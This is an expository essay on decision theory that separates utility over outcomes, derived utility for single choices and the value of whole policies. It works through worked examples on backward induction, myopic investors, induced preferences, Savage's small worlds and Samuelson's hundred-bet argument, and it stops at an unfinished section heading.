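# Two uses of "utility": guiding a single choice and evaluating a whole policy

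## Preferences, utility functions and policies

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a machine) should choose when the results of its options are uncertain. Its main tool is the utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each possible result. The standard advice is to pick the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability.

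Decision theorists use "utility" both for numbers that guide a single choice and for numbers that rank plans covering many choices. The two sets of numbers can differ, so a claim that is true of one can be false of the other. Explaining the difference requires some vocabulary, most of which comes from the theory of choice that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

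### Outcomes, lotteries and preferences

An outcome is a final result, described in enough detail to include everything the agent cares about. For example, a climber can consistently prefer life to death and still attempt a dangerous climb, because coming home from the summit and never having left the house are different outcomes, even though she is alive in both.

A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. It may happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Leaving it at home is a lottery with a 60% chance of getting wet and a 40% chance of staying dry with free hands. Taking it guarantees staying dry but encumbered, which is a lottery with one outcome of probability 1. A preference is a comparison between two lotteries,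 in which the agent either prefers one or is indifferent.

Suppose the walker ranks being free and dry first, encumbered second and wet last. This ranking alone does not determine whether to take the umbrella. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it. If the utilities are 8, 4 and 2, taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker should leave it. Since both sets of utilities rank the outcomes in the same order, the utilities must contain information beyond that order, and a theory of utility has to explain where it comes from.

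Buchak recounts in *Decision Theory* that Blaise Pascal made the first proposal, which was to value a gamble at its average payout in money. The game now known as the St. Petersburg paradox is a problem for this rule. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize is $1 if that happens on the first toss, $2 on the second, $4 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending adds 50 cents to the average payout, and there are infinitely many endings, so the average is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the logarithm of the player's total wealth instead, since an extra dollar brings less satisfaction to someone who already has many. That makes the game worth a finite sum, but it doesn't explain why everyone should have the same logarithmic curve, or why a person who will play only once should care about an average at all.

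### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern closed both gaps by starting from preferences and deriving the numbers. They needed four axioms about an agent's preferences between lotteries, which in a common modern form are:

1. Completeness. For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, the agent prefers A to C.
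3. Continuity. If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some mixture of A and C that the agent finds exactly as good as B.
4. Independence. If the agent prefers A to B, then mixing each with the same third lottery in the same proportion keeps that preference.

Continuity seems less plausible when some outcomes are extreme. Most people prefer a dollar to a cent, and a cent to death. Continuity implies that such a person would give up a certain cent for a gamble that pays a dollar but carries some nonzero chance of death, perhaps an astronomically small one. Some people who seem sane would refuse the gamble however small that chance was.

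A coin flip illustrates the case for the independence axiom. Suppose an agent prefers A to B. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets some lottery C. If it lands tails, the agent gets A or B, and must choose which before the flip. The choice matters only if the coin lands tails, and in that case the agent prefers A, so it should choose A. The axiom makes it possible to calculate the value of a lottery from the values of its parts.

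The framework also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries is equivalent to the one-stage lottery obtained by multiplying out the probabilities. It therefore ignores any pleasure the agent takes in suspense, and any use the agent has for learning the result early, unless the descriptions of the outcomes include them.

The theorem is that if an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

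Σ L(x) u(x) > Σ M(x) u(x),

where L(x) and M(x) are the probabilities of outcome x under each lottery and the sums run over all outcomes. Here u is the agent's outcome utility. The expected value comes out of the axioms with no appeal to what happens over many repetitions, so the theorem covers a gamble that the agent faces once.

The utility function is unique only up to its scale and zero point. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding any constant gives a function that represents the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. "Twice as much utility" has no meaning because moving the zero changes the ratio between two utilities. Ratios between differences in utility stay the same. In the walker's first set of numbers, the step from wet to encumbered is as large as the step from encumbered to free, and in the second set it is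 half as large. No rescaling turns one set into the other, so they describe two walkers with different preferences. The first is indifferent between carrying the umbrella and an even chance of being wet or free, while the second is indifferent when the chance of being free is one in three and the alternative is being wet.

### Measuring u by indifference

That last comparison also gives a way to measure utility. Suppose a person's possible outcomes are sums of money between $0 and $1,000. The scale and zero point are free, so we can set u(0) = 0 and u(1000) = 1. We then offer the person a choice between $400 for certain and a gamble that pays $1,000 with probability p and nothing otherwise, and vary p until they are indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.7, the gamble's expected utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. Indifference means equal expected utility, so u(400) = 0.7. The gamble pays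 $700 on average, so this person is willing to give up $300 of average payout for certainty.

The number has consequences for other choices. Suppose the same person is offered a 50% chance of $400. Since $400 is as good to them as a 70% chance of $1,000, the independence axiom lets us replace the $400 with that gamble, which makes the offer as good as a 35% chance of $1,000. They should prefer it to a 30% chance of $1,000 and give it up for a 40% chance. If they don't, they have either violated an axiom or misreported the 70%.

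The method does not depend on money. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, in its section *One-Off Decisions*, applies it to a delivery robot that may fall down the stairs and can wear heavy protective pads. The best outcome has a utility of 100 and the worst 0. Taking the short way with pads has a utility of 95 if there is no accident and 35 if there is one. The value is 35 because the robot is indifferent between that outcome and a 35% chance of the best outcome with a 65% chance of the worst. If the chance of an accident were 10%, taking the short way with pads would have an expected utility of 0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 95 = 89.

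Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contemporary decision theorists typically use it to mean a measure of preference. In the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, the preferences come first. A gamble has a higher expected utility because the person prefers it, so the higher expected utility does not explain why they took it. The utility function u is therefore not by itself a cause of choice, though Buchak describes a disagreement among philosophers about whether it also corresponds to something real in the mind, such as strength of desire.

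Forgetting this leads to two mistakes. The first is to read differences in u as differences in enjoyment. In the example above, going from $0 to $400 raises u by 0.7, and going from $400 to $1,000 raises it by only 0.3. These numbers came from choices between gambles, so they don't show that the first $400 brings more than twice the enjoyment of the next $600. The person may have chosen that way because extra money means less and less to them or because they hate taking chances, and the measurement cannot separate the two. The second mistake is to correct for risk twice, by favoring the lottery whose utilities are less spread out when two lotteries have equal expected utility. The agent's whole attitude to risk is already included in u, which was derived from their indifferences, so equal expected utility means that the agent is indifferent between the lotteries.

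### From many choices to one policy

So far the agent has made one choice. In a sequential problem the agent makes several choices, with chance events and observations between them. Decision theorists draw such a problem as a tree that branches at each choice or chance event, with an outcome at the end of every path.

Give the walker a second decision. In the evening she chooses between a valley route and a ridge route. In the morning she hears a forecast of "rain" or "dry", and then she takes the umbrella or leaves it. A policy is a complete plan that covers every situation that may arise. Hers needs three entries: which route, what to do if the forecast is rain, and what to do if it is dry. With two possibilities for each entry there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 policies. (A fussier count would add umbrella instructions for the route she did not take. That gives 32 plans, which fall into eight groups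 of four that lead to identical behaviour.)

To score a policy, list the complete histories that could unfold if the agent followed it, multiply the utility of each by its probability, and add. This is the definition in *Expected Utility of a Policy*, from *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, and the result is the policy's value. Keep the 60% chance of rain, suppose that the forecast is right 80% of the time in either kind of weather, and use the utilities 10, 5 and 0 for the valley. For the policy "valley, and take the umbrella only if the forecast is rain" there are four histories:

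- rain, correctly forecast: probability 0.48, utility 5
- rain, forecast as dry: probability 0.12, utility 0
- dry, correctly forecast: probability 0.32, utility 10
- dry, forecast as rain: probability 0.08, utility 5

The total is 2.4 + 0 + 3.2 + 0.4 = 6. On the ridge the view is better but the wind makes an umbrella awkward, so let the utilities there be 12 for dry and free, 7 for dry with the umbrella, 2 for rain with the umbrella and 0 for rain without it. The eight policies then have these values:

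| Umbrella rule | Valley | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Take it only if the forecast is rain | 6.00 | 5.36 |
| Always take it | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Never take it | 4.00 | 4.80 |
| Take it only if the forecast is dry | 3.00 | 3.44 |

The best policy is the valley with the umbrella rule that follows the forecast.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw that a table like this turns a sequence of choices into a single choice. The walker could write down her three instructions the night before and have a friend carry them out exactly. The probabilities of the outcomes would be the same as if she had made each decision when it came up. Each policy is therefore a lottery over outcomes, and choosing a policy is a single choice among eight lotteries, to which the theorem applies directly. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved this for games, where a full plan of play is called a strategy, and Ortega and Lee (2014),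 in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, use it for planning problems in general. Tossing a coin to pick the policy gains nothing, since the value of the toss lies between the values of the policies it might select.

Ortega and Lee acknowledge that the single choice of a policy hides the order of events and makes the policies complicated objects. There are also many policies to choose from. *Policies*, another section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, works through a fire-alarm problem with only two yes-or-no decisions, whether to check for smoke and whether to call for help. Checking can depend on one yes-or-no fact, which allows 4 rules, and calling can depend on three, which allows 2⁸ = 256, so there are 1,024 policies in total. A single yes-or-no decision that can depend on five yes-or-no facts already allows more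 than four billion rules. Nobody solves large problems by listing policies, so in practice agents need some way to score the choice in front of them.

In the walker's table, which route is better depends on what she will do in the morning. If she never takes an umbrella, the ridge beats the valley by 4.8 to 4, but if she will follow the forecast, the valley beats the ridge by 6 to 5.36. Her outcome utilities are the same in both comparisons, so a route has no score until her later behaviour is specified. When that behaviour is the best available later choice, economists call the score a derived utility.

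### Three scores with one name

People call all of these numbers "utility", which causes confusion in practice. *Distinctions when Discussing Utility Functions*, a forum post from the research group QURI, says this happened often when the group tried to write utility functions into software. The post separates a "terminal" function, which covers what an agent ultimately values, from a "proximal" one, which scores particular actions and situations such as gaining a dollar or having a headache. One commenter wondered whether some of these should be called value functions instead, but looked for a standard usage to support this and found none.

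Ortega and Lee point out that, for any policy, someone can construct an objective that the policy maximises. So an agent's choice procedure may select the largest value of some quantity (the agent's maximand) even though the agent doesn't care about that quantity.

| What gets the score | Example from the walk | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Final outcomes | Wet 0, dry and free in the valley 10 | Outcome utility |
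| Options in one choice | Valley 6, ridge 5.36, if she then follows the forecast | Derived utility, if the later choices are the best ones |
| Whole policies | "Valley, umbrella only if the forecast is rain" 6 | Policy value |

In the walker's case the scores agree, because the number for each route is the value of the best policy that begins with it. When do such scores agree in general, and what goes wrong when someone mistakes one for another?

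## What guides one choice when more choices follow

The scores agree whenever the agent wants the highest expected outcome utility and scores each option assuming that all later choices will be the best available. The usual way to find such scores is backward induction, which works from the last choice back to the first.

### Working backwards

By morning the walker has chosen the valley or the ridge and heard a forecast of "rain" or "dry", so she is in one of four situations. She only has to decide whether to take the umbrella. The forecast is "rain" with probability 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56, and after that forecast the chance of rain is 0.48/0.56, or 6 in 7. In the valley, taking the umbrella is then worth 5 and leaving it is worth 10/7, about 1.43, so she takes it and the situation is worth 5. After a forecast of "dry", the chance of dry weather is 8 in 11. In the valley, leaving the umbrella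 is then worth 7.27 and taking it is worth 5, so she leaves it and the situation is worth 7.27. The same calculation for the ridge gives 2.71 after "rain" and 8.73 after "dry".

The evening's choice is now between two lotteries with these numbers as prizes. The valley is worth 0.56 × 5 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 6, and the ridge is worth 0.56 × 2.71 + 0.44 × 8.73 = 5.36. These are the values of the best policy for each route, and she found them with five two-way comparisons. Backward induction avoids more work as the problem grows. The fire-alarm example has 1,024 policies but needs only ten comparisons, eight for whether to call and two for whether to check.

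In general, let V(h) be the worth of a situation h. At the end, when no choices are left, V is simply u. At every earlier stage t,

Vₜ(h) = max over acts a of E[Vₜ₊₁(h′) | h, a],

where h′ is the situation that comes next and E is the expected value. *Investing for the Short and the Long Term* applies this rule to an investor who adjusts a portfolio at fixed intervals up to a final date, and its term for V is the "indirect or derived utility function".

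This method always finds a best policy. For any policy, let W(h) be the expected outcome utility of following it from situation h onwards. At the end, W and V both equal u. Suppose that W is no higher than V in any situation at stage t + 1. The policy's value at stage t is an average of its values at stage t + 1, weighted by the probabilities that its act produces. That average is no higher than the average of Vₜ₊₁ with the same weights, which is no higher than Vₜ(h), because Vₜ(h) is the largest such average that any act can produce. So W is no higher than V at stage t either, and repeating the argument back to the start shows that no policy has a value above V₀. A policy that always picks an act with the largest average turns all these inequalities into equalities, so its value is V₀.

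The proof depends on scoring policies by expected value. The expected value of the whole tree is the average of its branches' expected values, weighted by their probabilities, so improving one branch while leaving the others alone never lowers it. Medians don't combine this way, so an agent who ranked policies by median outcome would have no such guarantee.

u and V agree only in the behaviour they produce. The walker's u assigns numbers to being wet or dry, while V assigns them to situations such as standing in the valley on a morning with a bad forecast. Each stage also has its own V. Epstein (1992), in *Behavior under risk*, notes that a theory of choice over time needs a sequence of utility functions, one for each decision time. For an agent who maximises expected u, this sequence follows from u and the tree, so it changes when the tree changes.

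### A bus fare and a bet

The two functions are easiest to confuse when both take an amount of money and return a number. *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, a forum post about betting, gives an example in which they differ greatly. A traveller needs $5 for the bus, and nothing else matters at the moment, so u is 1 for $5 or more and 0 for anything less. At the bus stop, someone offers a double-or-nothing bet on a fair coin, and the traveller can stake any part of their money.

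With $5 or more, the traveller can decline the bet and ride, which is worth 1. With $3, staking $2 gives an even chance of reaching $5, so $3 is worth 0.5. With $2, staking everything and winning brings only $4, so $2 is worth 0. The derived utility of money is therefore 0 below $2.50, 0.5 from there up to $5, and 1 from $5 on. If the stranger leaves, everything below $5 is worth 0 again, although the traveller's u has not changed.

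Whether a bet is still to come affects which offers the traveller should accept. Suppose a friend offers a 40% chance of $5 in exchange for the traveller's $3. If no bet follows, the traveller should accept, because $3 is useless. But if the bet is still to come, keeping the $3 gives a 50% chance of the fare, so the traveller should refuse. A researcher who used the indifference method to measure this person's utility for money would therefore put $3 at 0.5 when the bet is still to come and at 0 when it isn't.

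A second bet after the first changes the function again:

| Money in hand | No bet to come | One bet to come | Two bets to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1.25 to $2.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| $2.50 to $3.74 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $3.75 to $4.99 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| $5 or more | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 0.75 comes from staking $1.25 out of $3.75. A win covers the fare, and a loss leaves $2.50, which still has a derived utility of 0.5. Each further bet halves the width of the steps. With ten bets to come, each step is about half a cent wide, and derived utility below $5 is almost a straight line. Someone who cares only about having the fare would then judge gambles below $5 almost entirely by their average payout.

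### When an investor can treat each choice as the last

The traveller has to look ahead, but some other agents don't, because their derived utility differs from u at most in scale and zero point, which don't affect choices. Economists call such an agent's utility function myopic. Mossin (1968), in *Optimal multiperiod portfolio policies*, asked which utility functions are myopic for an investor who cares only about wealth on a final date.

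The answer depends on how the investor's money grows. Suppose that a portfolio a multiplies wealth w by a random factor R, whose distribution depends on a but not on w. If u is the logarithm, then

E[log(wR)] = log w + E[log R].

The portfolio affects only the last term, so the same portfolio is best at every level of wealth, and the derived utility one period earlier is log w plus a constant. If u is a power function, u(w) = w^γ/γ for some γ other than 0, then

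E[(wR)^γ/γ] = (w^γ/γ) × E[R^γ].

Again the best portfolio doesn't depend on w, and this time the derived utility is u times a positive constant. The same step applies to each earlier period. Setting γ = 1 gives u(w) = w, so the investor maximises expected money.

Mossin proved that logarithmic and power functions are "the only utility functions allowing myopic decision making". Tesfatsion, in *Global optimality of myopic economic decisions*, credits Mossin and Hakansson (1971) with characterising this family. Its members have constant risk aversion, in the sense that an investor with such a function puts the same share of wealth at risk whether rich or poor. *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*, a forum post, describes the family as "a wide class of utilities", which is misleading, since most utility functions are outside it. Mossin also discussed a larger class of weakly myopic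 functions, whose derived utilities differ slightly from the originals.

An investor whose utility is a power function rather than a logarithm keeps that function as their derived utility however many bets remain. A long series of bets therefore doesn't push almost every cautious investor's derived utility towards a logarithm, a possibility that *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* considers. If it did, very different people would have the same reason to bet as if they valued log wealth.

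*The Myopic Property in Decision Models* gives the conditions that investments must meet for these results to hold. Returns must be proportional to the amount invested, so the results can fail if there is a fixed trading fee or a salary that arrives partway through. The logarithmic and power functions, including the linear function and the convex ones that favour risk, are myopic if returns in different periods are independent. Only the logarithmic function is myopic if returns are correlated from one period to the next.

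An example shows why correlation matters. An investor with $100 can hold cash or buy an asset that doubles if a coin lands heads and loses 80% if it lands tails. Considered alone, the asset averages $110, so an investor with linear utility buys it. Now suppose there is a second period, in which a riskless investment doubles the investor's money if the coin landed tails, but no investment is available if it landed heads. Buying the asset leads to $200 or $40, an average of $120. Holding cash leads to $100 or $200, an average of $150. The investor should now hold cash, because the asset loses money on tails, which is when each remaining dollar can be doubled.

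For an investor with logarithmic utility, the later doubling adds log 2 after tails, whatever the investor holds. This raises the score of both options by the same amount, so the investor still prefers cash, as in the first period alone. Because the doubling adds to the score, it doesn't change the relative weights of heads and tails, as a multiplier that depends on the coin would.

### Signing a lease before knowing the salary

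In the examples so far, the agent could wait for the relevant news before making the next choice. People often have to choose before the news arrives. Suppose someone must sign a lease today and will learn their salary next month. A large flat is worth 10 to them if the salary is high and 0 if it is low, because then they could not afford it. A small flat is worth 6 either way.

If they are certain of high pay, they take the large flat and the job is worth 10. If they are certain of low pay, they take the small flat and the job is worth 6. If high and low pay are equally likely, the large flat has an expected utility of 5, so they take the small one and the job is again worth 6. So they are indifferent between certain low pay and a coin flip between low and high pay, even though they prefer high pay to low pay.

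This pattern violates the independence axiom. Under the axiom, someone who prefers high pay to low pay should keep that preference when each is mixed with an even chance of low pay. The first mixture is the coin flip and the second is just low pay, so the agent should prefer the coin flip. The agent's choices also don't fit any assignment of utilities to the two salaries. Indifference between the flip and low pay would mean that the salaries have equal utility, but the preference for high pay would mean that they don't.

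Yet the agent has done nothing irrational. Their preferences between complete outcomes, which include both the flat and the salary, satisfy all four axioms, and they maximise the expected value of one fixed u. The violation appears only in how they rank salary lotteries alone. These are induced preferences, which result from the agent having to choose a flat before learning the salary. The coin-flip argument for independence fails here because the agent has to sign the same lease for both sides of the coin.

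If the agent instead learns the salary before signing, they take the large flat with high pay and the small one with low pay, so the coin flip is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Only the timing of the news has changed. For a general probability p of high pay, the job is worth the larger of 10p and 6 if the news comes late, and 6 + 4p if it comes early. The difference is largest at p = 0.6, where early news adds 2.4.

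The general point has a short proof. Write p for a list of probabilities, one for each salary (or whatever the agent is uncertain about). Each act a that the agent could take now has an expected utility

f(a, p) = Σ pᵢ u(a, i),

which is linear in the probabilities. The agent picks the best act, so the lottery is worth V(p) = max over a of f(a, p). Now mix two lotteries p and q, taking p with probability λ and q with probability 1 − λ, and let b be the best act for the mixture. Then

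V(mixture) = λ f(b, p) + (1 − λ) f(b, q) ≤ λ V(p) + (1 − λ) V(q),

because b may not be the best act for p or for q. A function with this property is convex: a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The two sides are equal exactly when b is best for both p and q, so independence can hold as long as the same act stays best, and it is in danger where the best act changes.

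Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, states that independence requires V, or some increasing transformation of it, to be linear in the probabilities. A convex V therefore doesn't necessarily violate independence. For example, the square of a positive linear function is convex but ranks lotteries in the same order as the function itself. The V in the lease example does violate independence, because it stays at 6 until p reaches 0.6 and then rises, and no increasing transformation can make it linear.

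The effect can be stronger than in the lease example. Suppose an agent will be sent to work in one of two cities and has to rent a flat first, which is worth 10 in the right city and 0 in the wrong one. A posting to either city is worth 10 if the agent knows the city in advance, but only 5 if a coin flip decides it after the flat is rented. An expected-utility maximiser who is indifferent between two prizes is also indifferent between either prize and a coin flip between them, but this agent would give up a good deal to avoid the flip.

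Machina offers a way to keep much of the standard analysis in such cases. If V is smooth, the agent ranks small changes around any lottery like an expected-utility maximiser, using a "local utility function" that may differ between lotteries. In the lease example, the local utilities of low and high pay are 6 and 6 when p is below 0.6, and 0 and 10 when p is above 0.6. These are the agent's utilities for each pay level given the chosen flat. V has a corner at 0.6, where the agent switches flats, but a wide enough range of intermediate flats would smooth it out.

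### From timing to hidden acts

Economists worked this out over about fifteen years. Mossin described the problem in a note in 1969, and Michael Spence and Richard Zeckhauser developed it in 1972 for consumers who must decide how much to spend before they learn their income. An expected-utility maximiser with plans to make never does worse by learning sooner. This restates the convexity result, since the weighted average of the separate values, which early news gives, is at least as large as the value of the mixture, which late news gives.

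Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, gave axioms for an agent who distinguishes between lotteries by when the uncertainty resolves, even without a practical reason. Kreps and Porteus (1979), in *Dynamic Choice Theory and Dynamic Programming*, analysed problems in which such an agent makes many choices. A companion paper, *Temporal von Neumann-Morgenstern and induced preferences* (1979), connected these preferences to practical reasons for caring about timing by interpreting them as the result of choices that the agent makes before the uncertainty resolves. Machina (1984), in *Temporal risk and the nature of induced preferences*, extended the treatment to a somewhat broader class of preferences.

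An observer who sees someone pay for early news can't tell whether that person dislikes suspense or needs the news to make a decision, such as whether to sign a lease. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, formalize this ambiguity with a class of timing preferences that look as if the agent takes an unobservable action between two arrivals of information. A need to plan can't explain paying for late news, so someone who does that presumably values the wait, perhaps because it lets them keep hoping.

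Delayed risk probably doesn't explain most of the violations of independence seen in experiments. Machina's 1985 survey describes violations that are systematic and that often persist after experimenters explain the axiom to the subjects. But as Epstein points out, most of the laboratory evidence comes from one-shot choices, and a subject who learns the result at once has no other decision to make in between. Epstein does accept delayed risk as a theoretical reason for using utility functions that are not linear in the probabilities. Another reason applies when a group chooses a gamble that it will share in the best way among its members, since the group's preferences may violate independence even if every member's preferences obey it.

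Unobserved actions can also distort the beliefs an agent appears to hold. Under axioms given by the statistician Leonard Savage, an agent's choices reveal both its probabilities and its utilities. Kelsey and Milne (1999), in *Induced Preferences, Nonadditive Beliefs, and Multiple Priors*, consider an agent who obeys those axioms but can take unobserved actions that influence the probabilities. To an outsider, the agent's probabilities may seem not to sum to one.

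Suppose a student has an 80% chance of passing an exam with revision and a 20% chance without it, and doesn't mind revising. If offered a prize for passing, the student revises and values the offer at 80% of the prize. If offered the same prize for failing, the student doesn't revise and values that offer at 80% too. Someone who didn't know about the revision would conclude that the student assigns a probability of 80% to both passing and failing. In an earlier working paper, *Induced Preferences and Decision-Making Under Risk and Uncertainty*, Milne and Kelsey show that hidden acts can also produce "rank-dependent" preferences, in which the weight on an outcome depends on both its probability and its rank from worst to best. An expected-utility maximiser can therefore show a pattern that psychologists and economists usually offer as an alternative to expected utility.

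### Savage's small worlds

All of these examples assume that the tree has an end, where u assigns the values. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage doubted that anyone ever reaches it. Taken literally, the advice to look before you leap would require a person to choose a single policy for the rest of their life, in full detail, and Savage thought that people could not even plan a picnic that way. Instead, they isolate a small problem and treat its results as final. Savage called this small problem a small world. He called the complete problem, which includes every later choice and uncertainty, the grand world.

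Savage gives the example of a man deciding whether to buy a sedan, a convertible or neither. How much the man will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets the long holiday in a warm place that he hopes for, and on what he then does with the car. A small world, which is a simplified description of the decision, leaves out these later events and choices and treats owning each car as a consequence with a definite utility. In the grand world, which includes them, owning the convertible is an act whose results are still uncertain. The consequences in a small world are therefore acts in the grand world, and their utilities are derived from the utilities of those acts' possible results.

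This applies to most measured utilities. The person in the previous section who valued $400 at 0.7, on a scale from $0 to $1,000, was going to spend the money. The 0.7 therefore depends on prices, savings and what the person could buy for $1,000 but not for $400. If those change, the 0.7 may change too, as the worth of the traveller's $3 did when the stranger left.

Choices in a small world can satisfy all of Savage's axioms and still lead to wrong conclusions about the chooser's probabilities. Suppose a woman thinks a hot summer and a cool one equally likely, but any prize, compared with winning nothing, would be worth twice as much to her in a hot summer as in a cool one. She would rather win a prize if the summer is hot than if it is cool. Her choices satisfy the axioms, but someone who inferred her probabilities from them would conclude that she gives a hot summer a probability of two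 thirds. The mistake is to treat a prize as the same consequence in both summers, when its worth depends on what she can do with it in each.

Savage saw this possibility. He called a small world a real microcosm only if the probabilities it yields match those of the grand world. He thought the risk of being fooled in practice was remote, but admitted that he had no usable way to tell a real microcosm from a false one.

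## Refusing one bet and accepting a hundred

A bet considered alone is a small world in Savage's sense, and someone who considers it as one of a series may judge it differently. The economist Paul Samuelson gave the best-known example in *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963). At lunch, he offered some colleagues a bet on one coin toss, in which they would call a side and win $200 if they were right or lose $100 if they were wrong. One colleague refused because he would feel the loss more than the gain, but he was willing to take a hundred such bets.

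The hundred bets look attractive. They gain $5,000 on average, and 34 wins are enough to come out ahead, so the chance of losing money is only about 1 in 2,300. But the colleague also claimed to maximise expected utility, and Samuelson argued that someone who does that cannot refuse the single bet and accept the hundred.

### Samuelson's theorem

Suppose that u assigns utilities to final wealth, and that the colleague would refuse the bet at every wealth he could have before any of the tosses. These range from $9,900 below his present wealth to $19,800 above it. Let X be the result of one bet and Wₖ his wealth after k bets. Refusing at every such wealth w means that

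E[u(w + X)] < u(w).

So whatever Wₖ turns out to be, the next bet lowers his expected utility. Averaging over the possible values of Wₖ gives E[u(Wₖ₊₁)] < E[u(Wₖ)], and therefore

E[u(W₁₀₀)] < E[u(W₉₉)] < … < E[u(W₁)] < u(W₀).

The hundred bets are worse for him than no bets. Letting him stop whenever he likes doesn't make them worth starting. He refuses the last bet at any wealth, so his derived utility for money just before it is u. The same reasoning applies to the bet before that, and so on back to the first.

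The law of large numbers, which people who side with the colleague usually cite, concerns the average result per bet, but his wealth depends on the total. Over a hundred bets, the standard deviation of the average falls from $150 to $15, while that of the total rises from $150 to $1,500. Samuelson suggested that the colleague should have asked for a hundred bets of $2 against $1, which divide the original risk instead of multiplying it. Anyone with a smooth utility function accepts a favourable bet if it is small enough. Similarly, an insurer that doubles the number of ships it covers also doubles its largest possible loss, and its owners are safer only if more of them share that loss.

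The colleague may have been choosing whichever option would probably leave him better off. Samuelson found that this rule can produce circular preferences. Let X be a 51% chance of winning $1 and a 49% chance of losing $100. Let Z be a 51% chance of losing $1 and a 49% chance of winning $100. X probably beats doing nothing, and doing nothing probably beats Z. But if X and Z are independent, Z beats X about 74% of the time. The rule also doesn't fit the colleague's choices, since he also refused a series of two tosses, which had a 75% chance of leaving him ahead.

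### When the colleague is consistent

The theorem depends on the person refusing the single bet at every wealth level. Samuelson warned in a footnote that someone who refuses one bet may accept a long series if they would accept the single bet at higher wealth and losses at lower wealth are not too terrible.

All of the colleague's answers fit a utility function in which each dollar above his present wealth adds 1 and each dollar below it subtracts 3.5. One bet is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 350 = −75, so he refuses it. Two bets are worth 0.25 × 400 + 0.5 × 100 − 0.25 × 700 = −25, so he refuses those too. Three bets are worth about +56, and a hundred are worth almost 5,000. He is an ordinary expected-utility maximiser whose u has a kink at his wealth on the day of the offer. The theorem doesn't apply to him because he would refuse a single bet only while his wealth was within $60 of the kink.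 After one win or one loss, he would accept another bet.

Whelan (2024), in *Samuelson’s Fallacy of Large Numbers With Decreasing Absolute Risk Aversion*, credits earlier economists with examples of this kind but argues that the utility functions economists normally use don't behave this way. Absolute risk aversion, −u″(w)/u′(w), measures reluctance to take a bet of a fixed dollar size, and economists usually assume that it falls as wealth rises. Whelan shows that under this assumption, people need more wealth to accept a longer series of small bets. In one of Whelan's calculations for larger bets, which uses u(w) = −1/√w, a person needs $299 to accept one of Samuelson's bets, $338 to accept two and $801 to accept eight. Someone with $320 would therefore accept one and refuse two, the reverse of the colleague's pattern.

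These are tiny amounts of wealth, and Whelan thinks the colleague's strange answer was refusing the single bet. Relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth, is 1 for the logarithm and 1.5 for −1/√w. Someone with $10,001 and constant relative risk aversion would refuse the hundred bets only if that constant were above 8.5, and the single bet only if it were above 48. Both thresholds are far above the usual estimates.

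The option to stop also matters, though not under Samuelson's premise. Whelan cites Christian Gollier's result that people whose absolute risk aversion falls as their wealth rises may accept a bet as the first of an optional series even if they would refuse it alone. If they win, they can keep betting at a wealth where they like the bet, and if they lose, they can stop, whereas the colleague wanted all hundred bets.

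### Two bets under a logarithm

Megiddo (2023), in *Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets*, gives an example in which earlier winnings change a later choice. An agent chooses twice between $400 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing. Its utility is u(x) = ln(1 + x), where x is its total winnings. With only one choice, the $400 would have a utility of 5.994 and the gamble an expected utility of 3.454 (half of 6.909), so the agent would take the $400.

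These numbers cannot be added to score two choices. The utilities of two $400 payments sum to ln 401 + ln 401 = ln 160,801, which is the utility of $160,800. But the agent ends up with $800, which has a utility of 6.686. Adding would also imply that an agent who prefers the $400 once must prefer it every time, whatever they have already won.

What a second payment adds depends on the first. Megiddo calls this amount conditional utility:

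U(r₂ | r₁) = u(r₁ + r₂) − u(r₁).

Adding u(r₁) to it gives u(r₁ + r₂), so conditional utilities do add up correctly. Before the second choice they are:

| Winnings so far | $400 for certain | Even chance of $1,000 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 5.994 | 3.454 | $400 |
| $400 | 0.692 | 0.625 | $400 |
| $1,000 | 0.336 | 0.346 | The gamble |

The agent switches from taking the $400 to gambling when its earlier winnings exceed $799. An agent that gambles first therefore gambles again if it wins and takes the $400 if it loses, for an expected utility of about 6.62. Taking the $400 both times gives 6.69, so it is the best plan.

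Megiddo's conclusion that utility cannot be additive is too strong. If u depends only on total money, adding the utilities of the separate payments is wrong unless u is linear. But suppose the agent must spend each payment in the week it arrives. The outcome is then a pair of payments, and the agent can value it at v(r₁) + v(r₂), for some function v, without violating any von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom. Such an agent cares about how the money is spread over the weeks, so the total doesn't fully describe its outcomes.

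### Does a long enough series favour the gamble?

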